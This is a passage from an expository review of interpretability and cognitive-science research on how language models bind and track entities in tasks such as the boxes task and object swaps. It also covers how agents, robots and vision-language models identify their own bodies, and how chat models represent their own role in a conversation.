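The tags partly meet the first file test, which requires a record distinct from its contents. The same tag can go with Alice and France in one text and with Bob and Thailand in another, and researchers can move it from one pair to another. Tags can also distinguish things with the same name. Feng and Steinhardt used texts in which two people named Carol came from different countries and had different hobbies. Here too, swapping the tags reversed the model's answers almost perfectly. But the information about each Carol is still in separate pieces, which are linked only because the model can match their tags.

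On present evidence, the tags don't pass the second test, which concerns tracking. The experiments nearly always repeat each name exactly, so they can't show whether a tag stays with a character when the text later describes that character differently. The experiments do show that the tags mark places in an order, whereas a visual index stays with its object when the object moves. In Zhou's sentences, Alice and Bob share a number because they eat the same apple.

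If the model numbers facts, the numbers would not help it keep information about one person together. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, that Joe loves jam and that Ann plays the piano. The two facts about Ann would have the numbers 1 and 3, which don't show that they concern the same person. The model could still connect them through the repeated name, as lexical retrieval would, but not if the text called her "Ann" in one sentence and "the pianist" in another. To test whether the model has another way to connect them, researchers could look for a tag that the two descriptions share and that a sentence about another pianist lacks.

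The third test is that a record should gather and revise information, and there is a little evidence of gathering. Dai and colleagues tried texts in which one box held several objects, and the objects still tended to be closer to their own box than to other boxes along the order direction. They didn't intervene to see whether the model used this pattern. Testing revision requires texts in which the facts change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds hints that models also use position when an object leaves a box.

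As the fourth test requires, the model needs no identity premise to combine items that share a tag, at least when they appear in the same sentence. Given "Carol" and "hunting", the model could find the right country, and given the country and the hobby, it could find the name. No one has yet shown that a model can use tags to combine facts from separate sentences.

The fifth test is whether a model can merge or split records, and none of the experiments shows this. Wu and colleagues' programs come closest, because a line such as q = b is a kind of identity statement. But the network responded to it by carrying the number from one variable to the next, much as someone might reason from "H is Honey" each time she needed it. Someone who had merged her files on H and Honey would no longer need that inference.

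The tags clearly pass the sixth test, that a file should guide behaviour. When researchers swap the tags, the model assigns Alice's city to Bob, and when they move a pointer, the model's answer for Carla's drink changes from coffee to beer.

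## What language models do when the facts about an entity change

The tags described so far link words in texts that describe no changes. Testing whether a model also updates its record of an entity requires texts in which the facts about it change.

### The boxes task

For *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) wrote such texts about objects in numbered boxes. A shortened example might read: "The spoon is in Box 0, the candle is in Box 1, and the rope and the bell are in Box 2. Put the map into Box 1. Remove the bell from Box 2. Move the spoon from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The model has to complete the last sentence.

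| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description | spoon | candle | rope, bell |
| Putting in the map | spoon | candle, map | rope, bell |
| Removing the bell | spoon | candle, map | rope |
| Moving the spoon | empty | candle, map, spoon | rope |

The full task has seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and twelve operations. Kim and Schuster asked about every box at the start and after every operation, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 questions per text. They left out instructions to empty a box, because after such an instruction a model could ignore everything that had happened to that box before.

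Kim and Schuster took this care because an earlier result was misleading. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas had trained probes on texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid, and the probes correctly identified the contents about three-quarters of the time. Kim and Schuster found that in 87.6 per cent of cases the beaker was unchanged or empty. The probes were correct in 86.8 per cent of these easy cases, but in only 3.1 per cent of the others.

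Of the models that Kim and Schuster first tested on the boxes, only GPT-3.5 consistently did better than guessing among the objects mentioned together with the box. After seven changes to a box, it still listed all its contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. The Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the original contents. GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of code, and Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal later found that training on code helps models track entities (*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, 2024).

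### A running count or a pile of receipts

A shopkeeper can keep a running count of her candles and update it with every delivery and sale, or she can keep the receipts and add them up when somebody asks. The running count is much more like an object file, because it is one record that changes. But both methods give the same answer, so you can't tell from her correct answers which one she uses.

A transformer could easily wait until it is asked about an entity and then work out its current state from the earlier text, because attention can still reach the vectors for all the earlier words. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models do this, mainly in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained linear probes on the vector at the final "the", just before the model names the first object. The contents of every box might be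 readable there if the model had kept a running record of all the boxes. If it worked out the answer only when it reached the question, the vector should contain the contents of just the box in the question.

| Probes | What they predict | Accuracy in CodeLlama-13B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box the spoon is in, if any | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Local | Whether the spoon is in the box asked about | Near 0.9 | About 0.5 |

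These scores count only objects that the text mentions. Another set of probes detected very accurately whether the text had mentioned an object at all. The vector therefore contains information about the other objects, but the global probes could not identify which box each one was in.

The local score overstates how well the local probes find objects, because most of the objects in a text are not in the box asked about. The local probes found 63 per cent of the objects that were in the box, and only 57 per cent of the objects they picked out were there. The two kinds of probe still differ clearly.

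A model might also keep a running record at a token other than the final "the". Tang and colleagues therefore probed the box number in each instruction, where a model that updated Box 1 as it read could store the new contents. In CodeLlama, probes at these positions identified 29 per cent of the objects in the box, and only 13 per cent of the objects they predicted were correct. In the 70B model, the figures were 51 and 15 per cent. A linear probe could miss a running record, so these results don't prove that the models lack one, but they give little reason to think that the models have one.

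Tang and colleagues conclude that, once the model reaches the question, it collects the relevant pieces in parallel. In their probes, the earlier and final contents of the box became readable at about the same depth. If the model worked through the changes in order, one layer might, for example, retrieve the candle, a later one add the map, and a still later one add the spoon. Probes for the earlier contents should then have done best in earlier layers.

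### A removal tag on the wrong word

The models seem to link an added object, the map, to Box 1 by a lookback much like the one that links the candle to it, and they pass on the order of the two objects in the same part of the vector. However, when a text had a single instruction to put something in a box, CodeLlama usually named either the original contents or the additions but rarely both, and only about 19 per cent of its complete answers were right.

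Removal is harder because the words "the bell is in Box 2" are still in the text and the model can still attend to them, so something has to stop it from answering "bell". Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object lowered that object's rank among the possible answers, even when the question was about a different box. They suspected that the model attaches a "removed" tag to the object itself, rather than to the object in a particular box.

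Tang and colleagues tested this by erasing the tag. A probe could detect that an object had been removed by reading the vector at either the object's name or the box number in the instruction. When they deleted this information at the object's name in an early layer, the model named the removed object again. Deleting it at the box number made no difference. The model therefore had information about which box the object had left, but it used the tag at the object's name, which applied to every box.

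This never causes a mistake in the original task, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which it should cause mistakes.

| Situation | Correct answer | 13B model leaves it out | 70B model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | hat | 84% | 49% |
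| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text says to remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | peach | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a slightly unfair test, since a sensible reader might assume the writer meant Box 3. The situation with the pills is a better test because the instruction makes sense and there is only one correct answer.

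Erasing the tag at the object's name repaired many of these failures. With the hat, it brought the missing object back in 66 per cent of the smaller model's failures and 59 per cent of the larger one's. With the pills, it did so in 73 and 74 per cent. It worked in only 24 per cent of the smaller model's failures with the peach, probably because the model also has to represent that the removal came before the return. (The larger model made too few mistakes with the peach for its repair rate of 50 per cent to mean much.)

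These experiments mostly used plain texts without instructions or worked examples, and the models do the task poorly in this form. After one change to a box, CodeLlama gave a complete correct answer only 12.6 per cent of the time, even with empty boxes excluded. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8 per cent on the plain texts but 91.3 per cent after two worked examples, though the examples may change how it does the task. But Tang and colleagues found the sign of a removal tag that reaches other boxes in most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they examined, both with and without worked examples.

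### Swapping the boxes, not the objects

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies texts that move objects without naming them, as in "Swap the items of Box R and Box S". A model can't locate an object in these texts by finding the last sentence that mentions it, as it could after "Move the spoon from Box 0 to Box 1". For example, if Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, the model must say what Box R contains after R and S swap contents.

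The model might rewrite its record at the swap, so that R now goes with the sock and S with the rabbit. Or it might leave the original links alone and look in a different place when the question comes. Suppose the binding IDs of the three boxes are 0, 1 and 2. After a swap of boxes i and j, the second method turns a question about box k into a search for

- j, if k = i
- i, if k = j
- k, otherwise.

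When asked about R, which has the ID 0, the model searches for the object with the ID 1 and finds the sock at its first mention in the text.

Oh and Demberg found evidence for this second method by tracing how information travels through Gemma2-9B. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer. If the model had moved the sock into Box R's record, that information should have passed through the later mentions of the boxes. Only information about the boxes took that route, through the swap sentence and the question.

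They then looked for the parts of the model that produce these answers. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and Gemma2-9B has 672 heads in total. When Oh and Demberg kept the outputs of just 38 heads and replaced the rest with their averages, the model still gave the right object the highest score of the three in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for the whole model. With random sets of 38 heads, the figure was 34 per cent, about the same as guessing.

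One group of these heads seems to point to where the answer is. To test this, Oh and Demberg used a second text with the boxes in a different order.

| Text | First | Second | Third | Box R after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R, rabbit | S, sock | T, toy | sock, the second object |
| Other | S, egg | R, tree | T, toy | egg, the first object |

They took the heads' attention pattern from the other text and imposed it on the original. If the pattern means "look at the first object", the model should favour "rabbit", which is the correct answer to neither text. The score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79, which multiplies its odds against a word with an unchanged score by exp(6.79), or about 890. In a control test that changed the objects but kept the boxes in order, the same operation raised the score for "egg" by only 0.26. The heads therefore carry the location of the answer and hardly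 any information about the object.

These heads seem to find the location by matching tags. When Oh and Demberg changed the tag in the query, attention moved mainly to the other box's tag in 47 per cent of cases. When they changed the tags in the keys as well, the two changes largely cancelled out and the rate fell to 12 per cent. The pattern was much weaker in Gemma3-12B, and in two Llama models the effect came mostly from the tags in the keys. Small sets of heads could also perform most of the task in these three models, so the general method may be common even if its details vary.

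The model does record something before it reaches the question. When Oh and Demberg replaced the vector at the end of the swap sentence with one from another text, the answer changed somewhat for only one box. If the model had completed the update by that point, the replacement would have changed the answers for all three. The model seems to store information about the swap and apply it later.

Such notes become harder to use as they accumulate. If a second swap exchanges the contents of boxes S and T, the rabbit ends up in T. To find it from the original text, the model has to undo the latest swap first, going from T to S, and then the earlier one, going from S to R. If it took the swaps in the order of the text, it would go from T to S and wrongly arrive at the sock. Oh and Demberg tried texts with more boxes and an extra swap as a distraction, but they mainly studied single swaps, so it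 is uncertain how many swaps this method can handle.

### Small networks that work out every state

Other transformers compute the current state at every step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained mostly small models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, and the models had to give the current order after each shuffle. This looks like strong evidence for a running update, because the order after shuffle 50 has to be available at position 50.

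Judging by their vectors, the models seem to get that order by combining neighbouring shuffles into blocks, rather than by revising the order after shuffle 49. With four shuffles, one layer works out the joint effect of the first two and of the last two, and the next layer combines the results. Each layer doubles the length of the blocks, so seven layers are enough for 2⁷ = 128 shuffles. Revising the order one shuffle at a time would take about one layer per shuffle, so 100 shuffles would need far more layers than a small model has.

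Some of the models also used a shortcut. Any shuffle can be broken down into swaps of two objects, and it is easy to work out whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. This rules out half the possible orders. For example, three objects can stand in six orders, but an even number of swaps can produce only three of them. Models that learned the shortcut generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Which method a model learned could depend on something as minor as the order of its training examples.

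Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating in any of these models. Their results do show that a transformer can learn to have the current state ready at every point in a sequence, but they trained it to report that state each time. Ordinary text rarely rewards a model for knowing what is in a box that nobody asks about. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because the instructions in the boxes task name each object that moves. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the block method to follow situations in ordinary language.

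### Better answers than people give

The boxes task is more like a puzzle than a story, and people would probably want to take notes while doing it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) compared models with 48 people on short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, a woman puts a pen into a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts it into the box. The reader then has to say where the coin is.

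The easiest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest given to people had three objects and three places. People had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. They either typed the place or chose between two continuations, one of which had the character pick up the object from the wrong place. Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities the models gave to the two continuations, so that the test didn't rely on the models' ability to follow instructions.

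People's typed answers were right 87.2 per cent of the time on the easiest stories and 65.0 per cent on the hardest. When they chose between continuations, their accuracy fell from 89.0 to 76.0 per cent. They did no better with the object mentioned last, so the number of things to follow seems to have mattered more than how recently they had read about them.

| Models | Size in parameters | Result |
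|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 53.5% to 89.6% on continuations; about as good as people from 410 million |
| OLMo 2, trained to follow instructions | 1 billion to 32 billion | 55.3% to 93.5% on written answers |
| Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 | 70 and 72 billion | Nearly perfect at every level |

Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not just relying on where people usually keep particular objects.

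The choice of wrong continuations may partly explain the result for the smallest models. In four of the first six examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the character in the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentioned. A model could often choose correctly just by favoring places the story had already mentioned. This can't explain the larger models' written answers, where they had to name the right place themselves.

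But those answers don't require a maintained record either. In all the printed examples of the written questions, the right answer is the last place that the story gives for that object. A model can find the last sentence that mentions the coin and copy the place from it, without keeping the coin's location up to date while it reads about the wallet. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that accuracy alone can't show which method a model uses.

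This helps to explain how a model can answer better than people do without keeping anything like a running record. A person who reads a story once has to remember where things are, because she can't go back over the words. A transformer still has a vector for every word of the story when it answers. An experimenter could test whether a model also keeps a running record by blocking attention from the question to everything before the last instruction. The model could still answer if the remaining vectors contained a complete record.

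### When the record is in the text

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model could use it to keep the record it lacks internally. After "Put the map into Box 1", it could write "Box 1: candle, map". For the next change to that box, it would need only this line and the new instruction. Since each operation affects at most two boxes, twelve operations would add at most 24 lines.

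Written working should help with the problems described above. A model that would otherwise have to apply several swaps at once can apply them one at a time if it writes down the result of each. Tang and colleagues also found that information about removals at the box number fades as the text gets longer, and they suggest that written working helps because the model has to preserve that information only over a short stretch of text.

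Kim and Schuster found that GPT models were more accurate when they listed the contents of every box than when they listed only one. The effect was less consistent in Llama-3.1-70B. Listing all the boxes raised its accuracy from 65.5 to 73.3 per cent after four changes to a box, but lowered it from 69.4 to 64.0 per cent after five. The models wrote these lists only at the end, so the experiment didn't test a record that the model updates after every step.

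*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a test of whether language models use the intermediate results they write down. In multiplication and other problems with several steps, the experimenters replaced one of these results with a random number. The final answer often changed to match, so the written numbers affected the later steps as the values of variables do in a program.

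A model's written reasoning may not show all the information it holds. In one set of experiments, researchers took the internal vector at one word of a model's written reasoning and inserted it into a run where the same model had to answer an arithmetic problem directly. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that vectors from verbs and names of things led to successful reasoning more often than vectors from numbers. A reader who looked only at the written numbers could miss information that the model carries forward at other words.

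The text may also look like a record without being used as one. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the working can be wrong and that later computation can ignore it. To measure how much the working affects the answer, the paper proposes comparing a model's answers when it is given its own working, correct working, working with one small error, or irrelevant text of the same length. *Position* (2025), a paper from Arizona State University, argues that little concrete evidence supports treating such text as a trace of reasoning. We therefore shouldn't assume that every line does what it appears to do, but if changing a number changes the answer in the expected way, that number is clearly part of the calculation.

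Even a written record that the model uses is less organized than an object file. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that intermediate values appear in the text without an index or other explicit system for managing them. The model revises the record by adding a new line, so when it writes "Box 1: candle, map, spoon", the old line "Box 1: candle, map" remains, and the model has to find the latest line.

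### Older models and current ones

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates don't reliably indicate how the leading models of 2026 would do. The 70B model made far fewer removal mistakes than the 13B one, and models of about 70B parameters were almost perfect on the stories. Current models can also write out more intermediate steps before answering. The removal tests require only a model's answers, so anyone with access to a current model could repeat them.

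It is harder to know whether the method has changed. A transformer can still use the earlier words when it answers, so it has little need for a running record. A larger model might assemble its answers in the same way, but more reliably. *Grid-Bench* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests whether models can predict how small worlds change under explicit rules. High scores would show that a model can work out the changes, but researchers would have to examine or alter its internal computations to find out where it keeps the results.

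### Which file tests are met

| Test | Inside the model | In written working |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record distinct from contents | In part: a box's tag can lead to a different object after a swap | Yes, if each box has its own labelled lines |
| 2. Tied to its object by tracking | No for removals, which follow the object's name | Not tested: the tie is to a written label |
| 3. Gathers and revises information | Answers often reflect changes, but there is no good evidence of a revised record | Possible, by adding newer lines |
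| 4. Items combine without an identity premise | In part: CodeLlama rarely combined old and new contents | Possible, if one line lists all the contents |
| 5. Merges and splits | Not tested | Not tested |
| 6. Guides behaviour | Yes: erasing a removal tag or redirecting a pointer changes the answer | Yes, in the arithmetic experiments |

The model fails the second test most clearly with the two pills. The text introduces them separately and puts them in different boxes, but removing one often makes the model leave out the other. Models don't always confuse entities that share a name. In the experiments on fixed facts, they could tell two people named Carol apart by their tags. The removal tag seems not to distinguish between the two pills in this way.

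Whether language models pass the third test depends on what counts as revising a record. The best models would pass easily if they only had to answer correctly after each change. But the burning robot's program changed an entry in its record when it received the news, before anyone asked about it. On the boxes task, the models seem to do most of the updating only when they are asked.

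## Finding which object on the screen is oneself

A language model can keep track of pills and boxes without representing itself. A self file must also link one of the things a system represents to the system's own actions. Video games pose a simple version of this problem. A player who sees several identical figures on the screen has to find out which one she controls before she can make progress.

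In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2023) built several simple games in which players had to pick themselves out from a set of candidates to play well. The 124 human participants performed close to the best possible level. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms fell far short of it, although they can learn much more complicated games. These algorithms try out actions and adjust a neural network to choose more often those that led to a reward.

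De Freitas and colleagues start from the proposal that a self, in computational terms, is a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, together with the recognition that this body is the agent. The man in front of the mirror represented his body, including the burning trousers, before he recognized it as himself.

### Which figure moves when she presses a key

Suppose the screen shows four identical figures, and three of them move up, down, left or right at random. The player presses "up" and her own figure goes up. Each of the others has a one in four chance of going up too. After k presses, the chance that she has ruled out all three is

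(1 − 0.25ᵏ)³,

which is 0.42 after one press, 0.82 after two and 0.95 after three.

She needs more presses if she doesn't know what the keys do. She learns almost nothing from the first press, because any movement might be the effect of that key. She has to repeat keys and compare the results, as in this invented example.

| Figure | Key A | Key A again | Key B | Key B again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
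| 1 | up | left | up | down |
| 2 | left | left | up | up |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | still | still | still | still |

Figure 1 does different things after the same key, so it isn't hers. Figures 3 and 4 are perfectly consistent, but only because the keys don't affect them. Only figure 2 does the same thing each time a key is pressed and something else for a different key.

The player can find her figure without a description of it, since the four look alike and she didn't know where hers was. But she has to keep track of each figure while she tests it, as people do with Pylyshyn and Storm's identical crosses.

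Once she has found her figure, she can plan a route. If the exit is above figure 2 but to the left of figure 3, the correct key to press depends on which figure is hers. L. A. Paul, who worked on the games with De Freitas, calls this "the avatar problem". In *The computational self*, Paul proposes that people centre on themselves as physical agents in the real world in much the same way. Hanqi Zhou's slides on *Reverse-engineering the Self* (2023) summarise a related paper by Paul, De Freitas and two colleagues. In that paper's framework, an agent represents its own location separately from which objects are where, and uses both to choose its actions.

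The framework also covers re-centring, the paper's term for when an agent replaces its model of the situation instead of refining it. If control switched from figure 2 to figure 4 halfway through a game, the player would see figure 2 stop responding to the keys. Everything she knew about the walls and the exit would still be true, but she would have to work out which figure she now controlled and plan a new route.

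### Playing well without finding oneself

An algorithm can also learn to play well without representing which figure it controls. Suppose the controlled figure always starts in the top left corner and the exit is always two steps down and two to the right. The algorithm can learn to press down, down, right, right. This sequence doesn't refer to any figure, and it stops working if the figure starts somewhere else or the keys change.

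An older paper, *Human-level but not human-like*, reports that a deep reinforcement learning algorithm solved a game with a fixed layout faster when it received only the agent's location and no picture. The algorithm did not have to find the agent itself, and the picture only gave it more to learn. The paper suggests that such algorithms gain little from the picture because they start every game with no prior knowledge.

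The people in the 2023 comparison had years of experience moving their own bodies, and many had probably played video games. The algorithms may have done badly because they lacked this experience and not because they lacked some special representation of a self. The scores are also for algorithms of that time and don't show what current systems can do.

The alternative explanation works less well for games in which the controlled figure varies. A network with some memory that has learned from thousands of such games can do well in a new one only if its internal state after the first few presses depends on which figure responded. An experimenter could take that state from a game in which the left-hand figure responded and insert it into an otherwise identical game in which the right-hand one did. If the network then pressed the keys that would take the left-hand figure to the exit, at least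 until the screen showed the right-hand figure moving instead, it would be using a representation of which figure it controlled. A high score alone wouldn't show whether that representation was stored separately or mixed with everything else in the state.

Engineers face a similar choice when a robot breaks a leg. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes robots that first build a new model of their own dynamics from robots that search directly for behaviour that works. The direct methods often depend on the damaged robot still moving much as it did in an earlier simulation. A robot with a model of itself can cope with much larger changes and can use the same model with general methods for control and navigation. This fits De Freitas and colleagues' suggestion that finding oneself helps people deal with new settings.

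### Object-based models and the part that moves

Some recent learning agents divide the scene into slots, which gives them a separate vector that could represent the controlled object. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe one called ObjectZero. It predicts each slot's next state by

next slot(i) = N(slot(i), action, sum of E(slot(i), slot(j), action) over the other slots j),

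where E is a small network that works out how one object affects another, and N is one that combines the results. The agent uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one.

In one task, ObjectZero controlled a robot with three fingers, only one of which could move. It earned a reward if this finger touched the target before any other object. It received no readings from the finger's joints, so it had to learn from the picture alone what its commands moved. It learned faster than most of the methods it was compared with, but only about as fast as the best of them, EfficientZeroV2, which doesn't divide the scene into objects.

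ObjectZero has no slot marked as its own finger. The formula nevertheless suggests how to find one, by asking how much a slot's predicted future depends on the choice of action:

control(i) = distance between next slot(i) after "left" and next slot(i) after "right".

If the finger is at 3 on a line and a command can move it one step in either direction, the two predictions are 2 and 4, and its control score is 2. A block on the other side of the table scores 0. A block that the finger is pushing would also score high, so the measure would still need a way to distinguish a body from the things it moves.

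A related agent called COMET does give each slot a score between 0 and 1. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) combine the action with each slot separately and learn how relevant each object is to the decision. Over eight tasks, COMET had a higher average score early in training than the methods they compared it with. But a target that the agent is trying to reach may be just as relevant as the agent's own arm. The relevance scores also don't measure cause and effect, as Vakhitov and colleagues note.

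*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) tests for control more directly, using linear probes to predict the agent's action from one slot at a time. Most of the useful information was in a single slot when there were up to eight slots, and in a closely linked pair when there were more. An agent that learned by imitation had some success using these slots and none using any of the others. The slots most likely represent the body the agent controls, although the experimenters' probe identified them, not the agent itself.

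### A robot that looks for its own body

*Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a robot self-model as a general-purpose representation of the robot's shape and structure that the robot can acquire without human help. Engineers can instead write a model by hand, but it becomes inaccurate as parts wear out or break.

A robot can learn a model of its own body from a camera most easily when nothing else is in view. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) describes a method with three networks: one encodes positions in space, one relates joint angles to the form of the body, and one predicts the shape that should appear in the camera image. The original method needed clean outlines of the robot against a white background, so the robot did not have to identify which object was itself.

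In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a fixed camera to film a humanoid robot with 29 movable joints next to either a human or an identical robot. The system received the robot's joint readings and the outlines of both bodies, but no label showing which outline was the robot's.

The system used timing to learn which outline was the robot's. The current joint readings must match one of the two bodies in the current picture, but they probably match neither body in a picture from another moment, because the robot will have moved. One network turned the joint readings into a vector, and another did the same for each outline. Training made the readings more similar to the picture taken at the same time than to other pictures. The system weighted the two outlines by attention, so the better match counted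 for more. If the similarities are 0.9 for the robot's outline and 0.1 for the other, a plain average gives a score of 0.5, while attention can bring it close to 0.9.

Guessing between two bodies would be right half the time.

| Method | Beside a human (real) | Beside an identical robot (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with attention | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Matching with a plain average | 75.09% | 95.78% |
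| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

The last four are general vision-language models without training on the task. Their scores beside a human are hard to interpret, because a model could have scored 100 per cent just by choosing the robot. GPT-5.5 can surely tell a robot from a human, so its 43 per cent may reflect trouble with the format of the question. The second column is better evidence that these models couldn't match joint angles to a visible pose.

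Chen and colleagues compare their method to what infants do. By three to five months, babies detect the match between the limb movements they feel and those they see. The robot's test differs slightly from the game player's because it matches a posture with an outline in a single picture. If two identical robots stood in the same pose, one picture would not be enough for the system to identify itself, whereas the player could press another key to find out.

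Once the robot had found its outline, it used the outline to learn a model of the space its body fills in any pose. Chen and colleagues tested how much this depended on picking the right body by deliberately swapping some of its outlines with the other body's. The model's overlap with the true body, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 with every outline correct, 0.87 with 90 per cent correct, 0.72 with 70 per cent and 0.11 with 50 per cent. With a moderate number of errors, the model included a faint second body where the other one stood, so in object-file terms the robot was adding another object's information to its own file.

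The robot used the finished model to work out how to move its left arm to a small lamp, and brought the centre of its hand within 100 millimetres of it in 44 of 50 attempts. That standard is generous, since the hand is about 140 millimetres long, but the hand was close enough to switch on the lamp. When the robot had to reach through a round hole in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14 settings.

Other methods are more precise when the robot's body has already been identified. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, argue that a model can fit the images well and still have the joints wrong. Their model therefore represents the axis of each joint explicitly, using a few measured positions of the end of the arm. On a real six-jointed arm, it predicted the position of the arm's end with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model.

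### Learning one's colour from a mirror

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models a task much closer to the case of the burning trousers. Each model controlled a body in a simulated room and saw the room through that body's eyes, so it couldn't see its own colour directly. The room contained coloured cubes and a mirror that nothing identified as one. The model had to go to the cube that matched its own body.

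Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 90.5 per cent of attempts, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71.4 per cent and Ministral 3 14B in 9.5 per cent. The margins of error are consistent with 21 attempts per model, which would mean 19, 15 and 2 correct choices. Looking in the mirror wasn't enough for Gemma4 26B, which had it in view before every decision but chose correctly in only 57.1 per cent of attempts.

The models' statements about themselves did not reliably reflect what they had seen. In 62 per cent of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for its body before the mirror was in view. Ziliotto and colleagues therefore included versions of the task that had no mirror, where success should fall to chance, and versions that included a false statement about the body's colour.

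In the basic task, a model can succeed by treating the only body in view as its own. This fails in a harder version, where the room contains one to six other bodies, some of which may have the same colour. The model then has to find the reflection that moves when it acts, as a player has to find her figure on the screen.

### From a pointer to a self file

Matching commands to movements works much like a pointer: it picks out one record from several with the same contents, and keeps picking it out if the figure changes colour. Unlike a visual index, which can attach to anything that flashes, this pointer also connects the record to the system that sends the commands. A description can't make that connection by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* gives the example of Oedipus, who knows that the son of Laius and Jocasta was prophesied to kill Laius, but not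 that he himself is that son.

A person can still connect their self file to the wrong object. A child with an unplugged controller may press the buttons during a game's demonstration and believe for a while that she is steering the red car. Her shadow also moves whenever she does, though it isn't her body. The child's self file is still about her even when she wrongly adds "driving the red car" to it. Control is therefore evidence about which visible object's record belongs with the self file, but it doesn't determine whom that file is about.

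This would fill one of the gaps in the burning robot's program, which needed a person to type the command to merge the two records. The robot could instead raise an arm and check whether the burning figure raised one too. If the figure matched several different movements, the robot could merge the records and roll.

But Oedipus could not have discovered whose son he was by moving his arms. A self file also has to combine what a person sees and feels of her own body with facts she learns from other people, from memory and by inference. Chen and colleagues' humanoid uses a model of the space its body fills to guide its arm, but that model cannot represent a low battery or a broken promise. A person's self file would contain such facts, and she would still have it after she put the controller down.

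## How chat models mark their own messages

Much of what a chat model reads in a conversation is its own earlier output. Before each reply, a program turns the whole conversation into one long text, using a chat template that puts markers around each message to show its role. The model's replies have the assistant role, the person's messages have the user role, and instructions from whoever set up the conversation have the system role. Apart from these markers, the model's own words appear in the same form as everyone else's.

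*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested whether this role makes a difference inside 25 models from 14 developers, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them. The paper defines a model as having a self-index if its internal vectors distinguish text in its own role from text in the other two roles. A model has self-reference if it can also pick out its own messages when asked. The paper does not address whether models have experiences.

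### One text under three labels

Li and colleagues wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as one of a ledger page with three entries. None used the words "I" or "you". They put each description into three conversations, as an assistant message, a user message and a system message respectively. The words were identical, so any difference in how the model represented them had to come from how the template presented the message. In the main test the description opened the conversation, which is unusual for an assistant message. In a second version it followed a user's request for a short description.

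For each layer, they measured how far apart the three versions of a text were and calculated

ratio for the assistant role = distance(user, system) / average of distance(assistant, user) and distance(assistant, system).

Suppose the user and system versions are 1 apart, and the assistant version is 4 away from both. The ratio for the assistant role is 1 / 4 = 0.25. For the user and system roles, it is 4 / ((4 + 1) / 2) = 1.6. The role with the lowest ratio is the odd one out. If the three versions differed only at random, the assistant role would be the odd one out about a third of the time.

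Li and colleagues counted a layer as carrying the self-index if the assistant version was the odd one out for at least 80 per cent of 75 held-out texts. They counted a model as having a self-index if at least one layer after the first third met this threshold. They looked at both the words of the message and the last token before the model's answer.

Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version differed from the user and system versions at all 64 layers for all 75 texts. This difference kept 99 per cent of its size between the first third of the message and the last, while the difference between the user and system versions shrank by half. When the experimenters instead changed one ordinary word in an introductory sentence, such as "hospital" to "school", the resulting difference shrank to 39 per cent of its size.

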